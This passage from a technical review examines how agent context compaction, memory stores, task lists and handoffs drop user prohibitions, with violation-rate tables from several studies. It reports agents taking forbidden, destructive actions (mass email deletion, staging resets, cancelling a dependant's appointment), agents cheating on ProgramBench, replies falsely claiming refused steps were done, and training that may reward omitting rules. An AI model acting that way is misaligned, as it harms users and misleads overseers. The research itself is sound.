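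Repeated compaction also raises the violation rate, the share of runs in which the agent breaks a rule. In the benchmark from *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026), a session begins with a rule, continues with harmless work, and ends with a request to do what the rule forbids. Five of the nine rules are company policies, such as keeping email inside the company or purchases under $100. The other four forbid actions that models often refuse anyway, such as deleting a production database. A program checks whether the agent's final tool call broke the rule.

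The violation rate rose from 0 percent with no compaction to 78 percent after four rounds. This is higher than the 47 percent in Chen's main experiment for agents never given a rule, though the two figures may not cover the same models and tasks. In the main experiment, two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, also broke rules more often after one compaction than with no rule. Chen suggests that the summary presents the forbidden action as ordinary pending work but omits the rule against it.

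Chen's summaries are much shorter than those of most coding agents. When Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88 to 23 percent, and violations rose from 7 to 28 percent. The 300-word results are more realistic for a single compaction of a short history, because deployed scaffolds produce summaries closer to that length.

### Forms of compaction compared

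Chen ran the same benchmark with four forms of compaction. A recency window is a sliding window, and a hierarchical summary condenses the history in layers.

| Form of compaction | Violation rate | What happens to a rule in the first turn |
|---|---|---|
| Recency window | 38% | The scaffold drops it |
| Hierarchical summary | 36% | It remains only if every layer repeats it |
| Plain summary | 26% | It remains only if the summarizer includes it |
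| Oldest turn and newest turns, middle removed | 0% | The scaffold keeps it word for word |

A violation rate understates how often a rule disappears, because an agent that has lost the rule may still not break it. In the main experiment, agents broke the rule in 38 percent of cases where the summary had dropped it and in none where the summary had kept it. A recency window loses a first-turn rule every time, and agents using one also broke the rule 38 percent of the time. Agents using a hierarchical summary broke it almost as often, so that method probably lost the rule nearly every time too. Agents using a plain summary broke it less often because some summarizers kept the rule.

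Keeping the oldest turn scores perfectly because the benchmark always puts the rule in that turn. If a user added "don't reset anything until I confirm" at turn 10, the scaffold would remove it. The result supports keeping the user's first message word for word, but it does not show that this form of truncation preserves constraints in general. CONPACT's five-turn window retains almost nothing from the first message, but it does well on chat histories when the constraint is in the last message.

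The effect of compaction also depended on where the rule appeared. In tests with three models and the five company policies, Chen found that compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points when the rule came from the user, by 45 when it was in the agent's saved memory and by 33 when it was in a tool output. Violations did not rise when the rule was in the system prompt, which the scaffold preserved. The tool-output case is the closest any of these experiments came to testing a warning, but it used a policy document, not a notice buried in a log.

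Chen repeated the test with installable components, using 20 runs for each. AutoGen's buffer of recent messages dropped the rule every time, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash then broke it in all 20 runs. With LangMem's summarization component, DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke the rule in 95 percent of runs and GLM-5.1 in 70 percent. GLM-5.1 had broken no rules after Chen's own plain summaries, so a model that performs well with one summarization setup can fail with another.

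Min and Chen tested a later model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on 168 errands, measuring task success rather than rule violations. The user's request always stayed in the input. The agent succeeded in 84.1 percent of runs with the full history, 76.8 percent with OpenClaw's summaries and 53.2 percent with a recency window. The window did almost as well as the full history on the easy tasks (95.9 against 97.7 percent) but much worse on the hardest (18.5 against 69.8 percent). The recency window therefore did worse than a plain summary on both rule violations and task success.

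### Which models the results cover

In Chen's main experiment, each model wrote its own summaries and then acted on them. After one plain summary, the violation rates were 0 percent for GLM-5.1, 4 for Gemini-3.5-flash, 19 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 30 for Qwen3.6-27B, 41 for GPT-5.4-mini, and 59 for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Each rate comes from 27 runs, so small differences mean little, but the range from 0 to 59 percent is far wider than chance would produce.

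No study here measures constraint retention for a model newer than these and the three in the ProgramBench table. Min and Chen come closest with GPT-5.6 Luna, whose summaries still reworded tasks often enough to cause failures. Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models may write better summaries, which would make the problem shrink over time. Their evidence is that GPT-5.3-Codex, the oldest model they tested, kept 9 percent of the rules, while Claude Opus 4.6 kept 83 percent. These models come from different companies, so age may not explain the gap. A scaffold's developers would need to test retention with the exact model and prompt they plan to use.

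## Why summaries keep goals and lose prohibitions

In the Claude Code sessions, summaries lost about 6 percent of feature specifications but more than a third of process instructions and limits on scope. If the omissions were random, the loss rates would be about equal, so something must make prohibitions easier to lose. Several explanations are plausible, and they call for different remedies.

### The summarization prompt

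A prompt that never mentions constraints, such as Anthropic's one-paragraph default, gives a summarizer little reason to include them. But mentioning them is not enough. The prompt that Salle and colleagues used in OpenCode tells the summarizer to focus on "information that would be helpful for continuing the conversation" and lists six kinds of content, the fifth of which covers constraints along with the user's requests and preferences. GPT-5.3-Codex still lost most of the ProgramBench rules with this prompt.

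Wang and colleagues also tried a prompt aimed at constraints. It improved retention and compliance, but retention in the chat histories stayed below 40 percent. In another experiment, a user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and added, "don't act until I tell you to". The summarizer, gpt-oss-120b, used the Pi prompt, which has a heading for constraints, but only 25 of 100 summaries kept the instruction. In one session, the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user then told the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails.

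A better prompt helps, but the summarizer still has to recognize a sentence as a standing rule and give it space.

### The length of the summary

Chen tested the effect of length directly by varying the word limit. Tightening the limit from 300 words to 15 cut retention from 88 to 23 percent, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's violation rate rose from 20 to 65 percent.

Restating one of Chen's rules takes about 47 tokens, or roughly 35 words. A 15-word summary cannot hold the full rule, though a short form such as "internal email only" would fit. The full rule would take up less than an eighth of a 300-word summary, yet 12 percent of summaries of that length still left it out. A tight limit therefore causes much of the loss in very short summaries, but it cannot explain why longer ones also drop rules.

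Results from CONPACT, the test suite with planted constraints, support the same conclusion. Most of its 600-token summaries of long histories left out the constraint, although a single sentence would easily have fitted. Raising the limit helps only if the summarizer uses some of the extra space for rules.

### Distance from the summary request

According to Wang and colleagues, summaries keep late constraints better because those constraints are closer to the summary request, which comes after the history. They note that earlier studies of long inputs found instead that models used facts from the beginning and end well and facts from the middle poorly.

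Whether a summary keeps a rule probably depends more on the number of competing user requests than on the rule's distance from the summary request. With the Pi prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept nearly all constraints from the research histories but few from the equally long chat histories. The rule was in the first message of both, so distance can't be the whole explanation. A rule near the end may also survive because the summarizer treats recent text as current. Moving the summary request to the start of the history without moving the rule would help separate these effects.

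With the paragraph prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept only 8.4 percent of the constraints planted in the research histories. It had written those histories itself, so unfamiliarity with another model's work does not explain the loss either.

### What the next step needs

Salle and colleagues suggest that a summarizer keeps what it needs to continue the task. An agent has to know what it is building, which tests fail and which file it was editing, but it can keep working without knowing that the user forbade internet access, and may then use the internet. The difference between feature specifications and prohibitions fits this explanation, which the team offers as a hypothesis and did not test directly.

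The transcript may strengthen the effect. Work on a feature leaves mentions of it throughout the history, in file names, code, test results and the model's comments, and repetition makes a constraint more likely to survive. Obeying a prohibition such as "don't touch the billing module" usually produces no edits or test results about that module, so the prohibition may appear only in the user's message. This is an inference from the experiments on repetition, but it has some support from the GitHub sessions, where agents sometimes restated constraints and retention was better.

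Salle and colleagues point out that an agent in the middle of a forbidden action may have little incentive to restate the rule against it in its summary. In the ProgramBench runs, cheating began before the first compaction, so the loss of rules cannot explain why agents started to cheat. Some rules could therefore be missing because agents had already broken them, and a correlation between lost rules and violations could overstate the harm compaction does.

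### What files can restore

A lost goal usually does less damage than a lost prohibition because the agent can reconstruct the goal from its files. Salle and colleagues call current benchmarks "compaction-friendly" because the objective stays fixed, no user interrupts, and the agent's code and notes remain on disk. After a summary, the agent can reread those files and carry on, but the rules against cheating exist only in the conversation.

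This recovery works well enough to keep scores steady. GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether it compacted about 15 times per run, at the lowest threshold, or about twice, at the highest. GPT-5.3-Codex's ProgramBench score was also roughly flat across thresholds, although its summaries lacked most of the rules. Someone who looked only at the scores would conclude that compaction had done no harm.

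Some losses do lower benchmark scores. On PaperBench, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. The team also tried saving the complete history to disk before each summary so that agents could consult it, but this did not raise any model's score beyond the margin of error. Either the agents' own files already held most of what they needed to score well, or the agents made little use of the saved copy.

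Recovery is much harder when a task depends on details spread through the whole input. Salle and colleagues cite a study in which a GPT-5 agent with compaction scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, a web research benchmark, and 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on almost every line.

Summaries tend to repeat specifications that the code already reflects and omit prohibitions that are recorded nowhere else. An agent can use the files to recover from a poor summary, but that doesn't explain why the summary keeps specifications. A summarizer that relied on the files would leave those specifications out and use the space for prohibitions.

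A benchmark's choice of rules can also hide the problem. In Chen's main experiment, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for the five company policies, but by only 6 points for the four rules against actions that models often refuse anyway. A benchmark that tested only such actions would show little harm even if every summary omitted the rules.

### The shortest summary that is good enough

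Tirmazi and colleagues ask how short a summary could be if the summarizer were as good as possible. In their model, a condenser turns the history X into a summary of at most B bits, and an interpreter later uses the summary to answer a question q. In an agent, the condenser is the summarization call and the interpreter is a later model call. The question is whatever the agent later needs to know, such as whether it may run a reset.

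The condenser has to finish before the question arrives. A value function v then scores the answer between 0 and 1, and the error is the shortfall from a perfect score:

error = 1 − v(answer), where answer = interpreter(condenser(X), q)

Communication complexity, a branch of computer science, studies the same situation with two people. Alice knows X and Bob knows the question q. Alice sends Bob one message without hearing from him first, and Bob answers q. The one-way communication complexity, written R→, is the length in bits of the shortest message that keeps the error at or below a target ε.

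Theorem 1 states that the smallest sufficient summary is exactly as long as the shortest sufficient message. It holds for two kinds of error. The average error depends on μ, the probability of each combination of history and question:

B(μ, ε) = R→(μ, ε)

Worst-case error has to stay within ε for every history and every question, including the unlikely ones:

B(ε) = R→(ε)

In both cases, B is the minimum summary length. In the proof, Alice can use any condenser to write her message, and Bob can use any interpreter to answer. Conversely, any strategy for Alice and Bob gives a condenser and an interpreter. The answers are the same in both directions, so the errors are too. If the summarizer makes random choices, Alice and Bob can share them.

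The theorem lets designers apply known limits to compaction. Suppose an agent scans a project and notes its outside packages. A user later provides a list of packages with known vulnerabilities and asks whether the project uses any of them. The list could name any package, so a summary that always leads to the right answer has to identify every package in the project. Tirmazi and colleagues show that this takes about as much space as storing the packages uncompressed.

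A few prohibitions are much easier to keep. Three one-sentence rules take perhaps 50 tokens, so the theorem does not imply that a summary of ordinary length must lose them.

Tirmazi and colleagues acknowledge two limits to the theorem. It concerns only information, so it does not guarantee that a real summarizer can find the shortest summary or that a model can use it. It also assumes that the question does not depend on the summary. In a running agent the question often does, because the model reads the summary before choosing its next action. A summary that lists "delete the spam emails" as unfinished work makes the agent more likely to need the missing prohibition.

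### Average and worst-case error

An invented example shows why a summary that is good on average can drop an important rule. Suppose the history boils down to four notes of equal length, and the summary has room for three. The next step depends on exactly one of the four notes. There is a 40 percent chance that it is the goal, 35 percent that it is the latest test failure, 24 percent that it is the name of the file being edited, and 1 percent that it is the user's order not to reset anything. If the summary omits that note, the agent gets the step wrong. An unauthorized reset does 1,000 units of harm, and any other mistake does 1.

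| Note left out | Average error | Error when the next step is a possible reset | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 40% | 0% | 0.40 |
| Test failure | 35% | 0% | 0.35 |
| File name | 24% | 0% | 0.24 |
| Order not to reset | 1% | 100% | 10 |

A summarizer that minimizes average error will always leave out the order. It will do well 99 percent of the time and fail every time the agent considers a reset. Leaving out the order does about 40 times as much harm on average as leaving out the file name.

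The worst-case error is 100 percent for every row, because each summary fails whenever the next step needs the note it leaves out. Omitting a note at random would lower the worst-case error to 25 percent. Keeping three notes is enough for an average error of 1 percent, but a worst-case error of 1 percent requires all four. Tirmazi and colleagues note that, in general, guaranteeing a worst-case error never takes less space than guaranteeing the same error on average.

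Their model can also take harm into account, since the designer chooses the value function. If an unauthorized reset counts as an error of 1 and any other mistake as 0.001, the summary with the lowest average error keeps the order and drops the file name. This remedy requires someone to decide in advance how harmful each mistake is.

The example covers a single step, but a session continues for many steps after a summary. If each of the next 100 steps has an independent 1 percent chance of involving a reset, the agent has a 63 percent chance of facing the decision at least once.

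### Anthropic's service compared with a Bloom filter

Tirmazi and colleagues used the theorem to measure how close Anthropic's compaction service, running Claude Opus 4.8, comes to the best possible summary. They used questions about whether an item was on a list, because theorists have worked out the minimum summary length for these. They put 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, into a conversation and told the summarizer that the summary would be used only for such questions. The model then answered 200 questions, half of them about addresses on the list, using only the summary. The researchers repeated the experiment with three random selections of addresses.

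The model answered 50.5, 53.5 and 55.5 percent of the questions wrongly, no better than guessing. With the whole list in its input, it got 2 percent wrong, so compaction caused the failure. For comparison, a Bloom filter is a data structure that records the members of a set in a small block of bits. It never misses a listed item but sometimes accepts an unlisted one. A Bloom filter the same size as the summaries would get about a third of the questions wrong.

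The summaries were about 14,000 bits long, or less than one bit per address. They described the list in general terms, for example by mentioning its many fake PayPal pages, and included a note that an exact record would not fit.

This is weak evidence about constraints. At that length, even the best possible method would get about a quarter of the questions wrong, while a prohibition is a single sentence that fits in almost any summary. The experiment also covers only one service, model, prompt and kind of question, as Tirmazi and colleagues point out. It does show that knowing the questions in advance does not guarantee a useful summary. If a summarizer described a long list of rules in the same general way, it might mention that the user had set safety limits without stating any of them.

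### Summaries trained on task success

Some developers now train models to summarize instead of relying on a prompt. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, does this for its Composer models. *Training Composer for longer horizons*, by Cassano and Rush, describes the method, which uses reinforcement learning to make outputs that lead to a high score more likely. During training, Composer works until its input reaches a set length, writes a summary and continues from it, sometimes several times. The final score for the task applies to everything the model wrote, including the summaries, so training favors summaries that led to high scores.

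Cursor compared Composer's summaries with ones produced by a carefully tuned prompt thousands of tokens long. Composer's prompt contained little more than a request to summarize the conversation. Its summaries were about 1,000 tokens long, while the tuned prompt's averaged more than 5,000. On Cursor's internal coding benchmark, Composer's summaries halved the error caused by compaction compared with the tuned prompt's. Cursor's post gives no figures for how well the summaries preserved constraints.

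Cassano and Rush include a summary that Composer wrote while getting the game Doom to run on a simulated processor. Its sections cover the user's goal, the implementation, errors and fixes, remaining work and file locations, but none covers limits set by the user. The one prohibition it contains is against stripping the finished program, because the simulator needs its symbol table to find where to start. An agent that ignored this warning would fail the task, so keeping it in the summary helps the model's score.

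The same summary records that the agent had rewritten parts of the simulator script the user had supplied. The published part of the request does not forbid this. If the user had forbidden it and the final test had not checked whether the agent complied, the score would not have rewarded the model for keeping the prohibition in its summary.

*ReSum* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to answer hard questions by searching the web and working from summaries. The agents earned a reward of 1 for each correct final answer and 0 otherwise, while a separate summarizer learned by imitating more than 9,000 summaries written by gpt-oss-120b. The summarization prompt limits the summary to information that "directly contributes to answering the question" and excludes anything uncertain. If developers used a similar prompt for other tasks, it could exclude a tentative warning, such as a note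 that a command may delete backups.

ReSum's scaffold repeats the original question word for word after every summary, so a rule in the question would survive even if the summary omitted it. Training can also enforce a rule about method through the reward. In ReSum's training, a run ends with a reward of zero if the agent departs from the required output format.

Developers have also trained large open models with compaction. *CompactionRL* (2026) reports that its method raised GLM-4.5-Air's success rate by 7 points on SWE-bench Verified, to 66.8 percent, and by 3.1 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, to 24.5 percent. The developers of GLM-5.2 used the method in its training.

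If the training score ignores how the agent did the work, it doesn't reward summaries for keeping prohibitions. Suppose two summaries of a ProgramBench run are the same length, but one includes the rule against copying the original program and the other describes a build error instead. If the score counts only passed tests, training favors the summary with the build error. Training may even favor omitting the rule, because an agent that no longer sees it could copy the original and pass more tests. This is an inference from how the training works, and measuring how often summaries keep prohibitions before and after such training would test it. Penalizing runs in which the agent breaks a stated rule would favor summaries that keep prohibitions, but only if the training tasks include such rules and something checks whether the agent obeyed them.

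## Memory stores, task lists and handoffs between agents

Warnings can also disappear when work passes to a new session or another agent. A memory store holds notes for later sessions, a task list records which steps are done or still open, and a handoff report carries results from one agent to another. In each case, a model works from a short record instead of the user's own words, so it may never receive a warning left out of that record.

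### From a rule to a note

Suppose a user tells an agent, "The staging database is shared, never reset it on weekdays." A staging database holds the data for a test copy of a system. Before the rule can guide a later session, the agent or scaffold has to choose what to write down, condense it, retrieve the note in that session and place it in the model's input. Suppose the stored note is only "project uses staging database". The following Tuesday, a new session needs clean data for a failing test. The model reads the note and resets a database that other people are using.

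The note is true, so it doesn't look like an error. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, describes stored items by properties such as scope (when and to whom an item applies), provenance (where it came from) and whether the item is evidence, a preference or a policy. The staging note omits the weekday scope and presents a policy as background information. It also omits the reason for the rule, which is that the database is shared. An agent that knew this might have held off even without a prohibition.

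The rule can also disappear at the other steps. The agent may save only the fix for the bug it was working on. The store may hold the rule word for word, but a search for notes about the failing test may not return it. The scaffold may load only the start of a notes file, as Claude Code does, and the rule may come later. If each of the four steps kept the rule 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the rule would reach the model about 66 percent of the time.

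### What current stores save

Most memory systems have a model decide what to save. Mem0 and A-MEM are widely studied open-source examples, and Letta grew out of a research system called MemGPT. The table's descriptions of these systems come from *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) and *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026). The entry for OpenClaw and Hermes, two personal assistants, comes from *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026). PraxisMem and DiscernMem are research designs from *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) and *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026).

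| System | What it writes | How a later session gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | Separate facts that a model extracts, adds, updates or deletes | Similarity search |
| A-MEM | Descriptive notes with links to related notes | Similarity search, then linked notes |
| Letta | Older messages, moved to storage when the conversation outgrows its limit | The model calls a search function |
| OpenClaw, Hermes | A user profile, a memory file and reusable skills | Files that persist between sessions |
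| PraxisMem | A user file with a place for current preferences or constraints, plus dated events and skills | A short extract chosen for the task |
| DiscernMem | At most one rule per finished run, with conditions for using and avoiding it | A model selects rules and checks their scope |

Similarity search turns the request and each note into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and returns the notes closest to the request.

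Mem0 stores standalone facts, such as that the user is vegetarian. A prohibition can be stored this way ("the user forbids weekday resets of the staging database"), but only if the extracting model considers it worth keeping. PraxisMem and DiscernMem have a more obvious place for prohibitions. In DiscernMem, "on weekdays" could go in the conditions for avoiding a reset. But a run yields at most one rule, which could be about the test suite instead.

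OpenClaw also has the agent save notes before it compacts a session. These notes can preserve a user's rule that the summary would have dropped. They are less useful for warnings in tool outputs, because OpenClaw may already have shortened or cleared the old outputs.

### Conditions lost in writing

Garg and colleagues came closest to directly testing how memory stores treat conditions. Each test item is a short text about an invented character who has a habit that holds only under a certain condition. For example, Thorne builds clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. After the memory system stores the text, a model must say whether Thorne would start building at 5 out of 10. In one failure, the retrieved notes included that Thorne builds automatons and keeps a motivation chart, but left out the threshold.

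The test has 100 easy questions, where one sentence states the whole rule, and 100 hard ones, where the rule is spread over three sentences without words such as "only when" and "unless". On the hard questions, all four systems tested (Mem0, A-MEM, SimpleMem and StructMem) condensed too much, changing the rule or dropping details it depended on. A user's plain prohibition is more like the easy version, so these failures probably overstate the risk that a memory system will distort it. But a user may also spread a rule over several messages, for example by explaining in one that the database is shared and mentioning weekdays in another.

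Garg and colleagues also gave the memory systems a stronger internal model, but this did not improve accuracy on most tasks and sometimes lowered it. Retrieving more notes helped little when the system had dropped the condition while writing them. A baseline that stored each text word for word did best on the conditional questions but worst on questions that required finding several scattered facts. *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) likewise warns that a system that keeps extracted facts and discards the dialogue loses detail permanently.

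*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) audited what personal agents had saved from earlier conversations. OpenJarvis, one of these agents, kept the scope restrictions for only 4 to 11 percent of the limited proposals it saved. In 27 to 47 percent of cases where a user had revised something, Hermes still held the old value. Of the saved proposals that the user had never accepted, 86 to 100 percent appeared as confirmed. A suggestion to reset the staging database at weekends could therefore be saved as a statement that the team resets it then.

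A saved note that omits a limit can also turn a narrow permission into a broad one. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user asked an agent to delete a scheduled job. The agent asked for confirmation, and the user replied that it didn't need to confirm "on this". The saved note began, "Do not ask for confirmation on destructive/irreversible actions." In another example, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a note saved during a different chore led the agent to cancel what looked like a duplicate appointment without checking. The appointment belonged to a dependant, who then missed an enrollment deadline. The agent cancelled it in 10 of 10 runs with the note and in none of 10 without it. These examples show that a saved note can cause harm by itself, but they don't measure how often agents save such notes.

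### Notes that a search does not return

In *MEMAUDIT*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested separately what a memory store contains and what its search returns. They simulated 50 users, each with 31 hidden characteristics, such as skills, past events and preferences about how an assistant should help. An agent helped each user with 31 tasks designed to reveal these characteristics without naming them. GPT-5.4-mini then tried to reconstruct each characteristic, once from the agent's whole memory store and once from the five notes that a search returned. A judge scored each reconstruction from 0 to 1.

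Every system, including an agent with no memory, completed at least 99.87 percent of the tasks, so task success did not measure the quality of the memory. The reconstruction scores were much lower.

| Store | Whole store | Five retrieved notes | Preferences, five notes | Past events, five notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every turn word for word | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| A-MEM | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
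| Mem0 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.24 |

Condensing barely lowered scores, since Mem0 and A-MEM scored within about 0.01 of a store that kept everything word for word. That store still fell 0.38 short of a full score. Lost text cannot explain the shortfall, so either the conversations contained too little evidence or the reader failed to interpret it. Retrieval lowered scores by between 0.07 and 0.14 points.

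These results seem to conflict with Garg's, where condensing caused most of the damage to conditions, probably because the two tests measure different things. A condensed note can still convey a broad trait such as caution with money, which shows up in many turns, but a threshold or an exception depends on a few exact words. The weekday rule is closer to Garg's conditions.

*MEMAUDIT* has no category for prohibitions. Its preferences mostly concern tone, format and level of detail, which users state directly. Ma and colleagues attribute the low scores for past events to notes that record an event without its consequence. The staging rule is like a preference because the user states it directly, though perhaps only once. It is also like a past event because a note of it is useful only if it includes the condition.

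Retrieval would probably work less well for a prohibition than these scores suggest. The reader searched with a fixed query for each characteristic, so its searches always targeted the information it needed. An agent repairing a test searches for notes about the test and has no reason to search for a ban on resets. Zhou and colleagues also report that retrieval becomes less accurate as the conversation between the evidence and the question gets longer.

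Loading the whole store avoids the search but works only while the store is small. One system in *MEMAUDIT* saved an average of 471 notes of about 1,000 characters each, too many to fit in the reader's input, and its whole-store score fell to 0.13.

### Notes that reach the model

A retrieved rule still has to be in the input when the model chooses the action. A note loaded at the start of a session may be tens of thousands of tokens back by the time the agent considers a reset. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) describes a separate memory agent that runs at every step and can insert a reminder into the next model call. The reminder could then arrive just before the reset, but this design requires an extra model call per step.

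The model also has to turn the rule into the right action. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes a user who dislikes cooking for dates because of the preparation and cleanup. The agent retrieved this preference and avoided suggesting a home-cooked dinner, but it still suggested a relaxed cooking class. An agent that remembers the staging rule could also avoid the reset command but delete all the tables another way.

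Some stored rules are out of date. If the team gets a staging database for each project, the weekday rule only slows the agent down. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) studies which inherited constraints an agent checks when it can verify only a few. In one set of 300 episodes with a single check, the agent used it on the constraint under test in 131 episodes and on a decoy in the other 169. With two checks, it checked the tested constraint in 299. Recording each rule's date and reason would make it easier to decide which rules need checking.

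### Few direct tests of prohibitions

There is much more evidence about lost facts than about lost constraints. Apart from the OpenJarvis audit, which counted restrictions on proposals, none of these studies measures how often a store keeps a user's limits on what an agent may do.

*MemRiskBench* (Jiang, Yuan and Li, 2026) tests explicit "do not" constraints over long interactions. A user or policy states a constraint, unrelated turns follow, and a program checks whether a later action breaks it. Five models each broke between 0 and 3 of 24 constraints, or 9 of 120 in total. But the models read the events in order and did not depend on a memory store to carry the constraint, so the test measures whether they obey a rule that is present in their input. The results are also limited to small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and to episodes of at most 25 turns.

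To test this directly, researchers could give an agent the staging rule in one session, start a second session that carries over only the store, and assign a task for which a reset would be an easy shortcut. Saving the store's contents and the exact model input would show at which step the rule disappeared. Control runs with the rule in the input would show how often the agent resets anyway.

### Task lists

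A task list is more structured than a memory note, since it needs only a status for each step. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested whether agents follow such a list when it is accurate. The user gives the agent a project plan, such as a purchase with 10 or 15 steps, in which some steps must wait for others. Over 44 turns, the user asks for steps out of order, cancels one, and mentions finished steps in ways an agent could mistake for an order to repeat them. A run succeeds only if the agent does every permitted, requested step once, repeats a step only when told to, and does nothing else.

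The study compares four ways of giving the agent the project's state. In the first, the agent has only the conversation. In the second, it also sees an accurate checklist at every turn. In the third, called directives, a program outside the model identifies which step the user means and adds an instruction, for example that the step is blocked. In the fourth, called enforcement, the program also rejects actions that would violate the recorded state. The table gives the share of successful runs for 10-step projects, with 128 runs per cell.

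| What the agent receives | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, reasoning each turn | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| Accurate checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| Directives | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| Enforcement | 98% | 95% | 98% |

In one run, an agent received a second request for a step that the checklist marked as done. It wrote "already marked DONE in the checklist, but we proceed" and repeated the step. The checklist entry was correct and in the agent's input, so a better memory store would not have helped.

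On 10-step projects, reasoning at each turn removed most of the difference between the methods. Stating the rule clearly also helped strong models. DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning succeeded in 16 of 32 runs when the plan did not say that each step should happen only once, and in all 32 when it did. Without reasoning, the same change raised the number of successes only from 4 to 11.

The agent succeeded more often with a checklist it wrote itself (70 and 79 percent for the two project sizes) than with the accurate one supplied to it (55 and 59 percent). Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing down the state influences the agent more than reading it. But nothing checked the agent's entries, and it still repeated finished steps 21 to 27 times per 128 runs.

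Memory retrieval was a poor substitute for the full conversation. When the agent received the plan, the last two exchanges and either Mem0's notes or the five most similar passages, it succeeded in at most 2 percent of runs. Most failures were omitted steps, so this result does not show that retrieval makes agents break prohibitions. With the full conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 38 and 50 percent of runs for the two project sizes. Adding the five passages to the conversation raised success to 67 and 71 percent, while adding Mem0's notes instead made little difference, at 43 and 45 percent.

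The program's record can also be wrong. When another model reworded the user's requests, the program matched about 97.6 percent of turns to the right step, making roughly one mistake per 44-turn conversation. Success fell from 92 to 58 percent with directives and from 100 to 78 percent with enforcement. On PM-Bench, where the agent has to recognize from free text when an intention is due, Qwen3-235B did better when shown the record (77 percent) than with directives or enforcement (70 to 72 percent).

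These results apply most directly to orders such as "don't reset until I confirm", which are like a step that has to wait for another. They apply less directly to the weekday rule, which depends on the date and has no step that completes it. Zhang and colleagues also left out limits that expire or conflict. Their test on τ²-bench, a customer service benchmark, is closer to a test of standing rules. Enforcing the benchmark's airline policy raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39 to 54 percent but didn't change that of the smaller Qwen model, which rarely attempted forbidden changes.

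### Handoffs between agents

An agent that splits its work among sub-agents hands off information in both directions, through the instructions it writes and the reports it gets back. If the main agent knows the staging rule but asks a sub-agent only to get the failing test to pass, the sub-agent won't know the rule. Multi-session memory has the same problem, but with sub-agents the loss can happen within minutes, while the user's sentence stating the rule is still in the main agent's input.

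A sub-agent may also discover a warning and leave it out of its report. Sehgal and colleagues measured how often reports were missing. Their diagnostic agent divides an investigation among workers, and a final writer produces the verdict from their results. In a campaign with 554 workers, handing over results was voluntary, and 98 workers (18 percent) handed over nothing. The final writer's input did not distinguish workers that had found nothing from workers that had found something and failed to report it, so a missing report appeared to mean that nothing had been found.

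About half of the 554 workers stopped at exactly their limit on tool-calling turns, so some may have ended before they could report. Sehgal and colleagues later made the handoff automatic. Their counts come from the agent's normal operation and do not measure how many wrong verdicts resulted from missing reports.

An automatic handoff guarantees that a report arrives, but not that it includes warnings. Suppose a worker has to find out why a deployment failed, and while investigating reads that the reset command wipes the backup. Its report names the failed step, which fully answers the question, but leaves out the warning. The final writer then recommends a reset. This omission is harder to catch than a missing report, because the writer has an answer and no sign that the worker saw anything else.

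An agent can also report work it never did. In the task-list experiment, enforcement refused 86 of the smaller Qwen model's actions, and in 70 of these cases the model's reply read as if it had completed the step. In a repeat test that told the model about each refusal in the same turn, this happened after none of the 89 refusals. Without such a notice, an agent that received the reply as a handoff would mark the step as done and might start work that depended on it.

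## Whether the scaffold or the model explains a missed caution

The Qwen agent that repeated a step marked as done had the correct checklist entry in its input, so the model was at fault. In the invented staging example, the agent reset the database because its notes left out the rule, and a different model might have done the same. An accident report would describe both cases in much the same way, as an agent that had instructions and broke them.

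### Splitting the violation rate

An investigator with many runs can sort them by whether the caution was in the model's input when it requested the forbidden action, or when it could have done so. The violation rate is then a weighted average:

violation rate = P(absent) × V(absent) + P(present) × V(present)

P(absent) is the share of runs in which the caution was missing from the input, and V(absent) is the violation rate in those runs. P(present) and V(present) are the same quantities for runs in which the input included the caution.

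The scaffold has the most influence on P(absent), the probability that the caution is missing from the model's input. V(present) measures how often the model disregards a caution it has received. V(absent), which measures how often the agent does what the caution warned against when the caution is missing, depends on both the model and the scaffold. A model that asks before any bulk deletion does little damage without a rule, while a summary that lists the deletion as the next step makes damage more likely.

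The first term overstates the scaffold's share, because some agents would have broken the rule even with the rule in their input. The part of the violation rate that disappears if the scaffold always keeps the caution is

P(absent) × (V(absent) − V(present))

This holds only if the runs that lost the caution otherwise resemble the runs that kept it. They may differ, because a long, messy session can both cause a summarizer to drop a rule and make the agent careless.

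### Four conditions to compare

An experiment avoids that problem by keeping the task fixed and changing only what the model reads. Wang and colleagues compared four conditions in CONPACT. In the version where gpt-oss-120b wrote its own replies and tool calls, they measured how often it violated six constraints in long tool-use histories.

| Condition | What the model reads | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
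| Full history | The whole session, with the constraint in the first message | 26.6% |
| Compacted | A shortened version of that session | 68.2% |
| No constraint | The whole session, without the constraint | 72.2% |
| Constraint restored | The shortened version, with the constraint added at the end | 0.3% |

These rates leave out replies that the judge could not classify. Counting all of those replies as obedient or all as violations puts the full-history rate between 23 and 37 percent and the compacted rate between 59 and 73 percent, so the ranges do not overlap.

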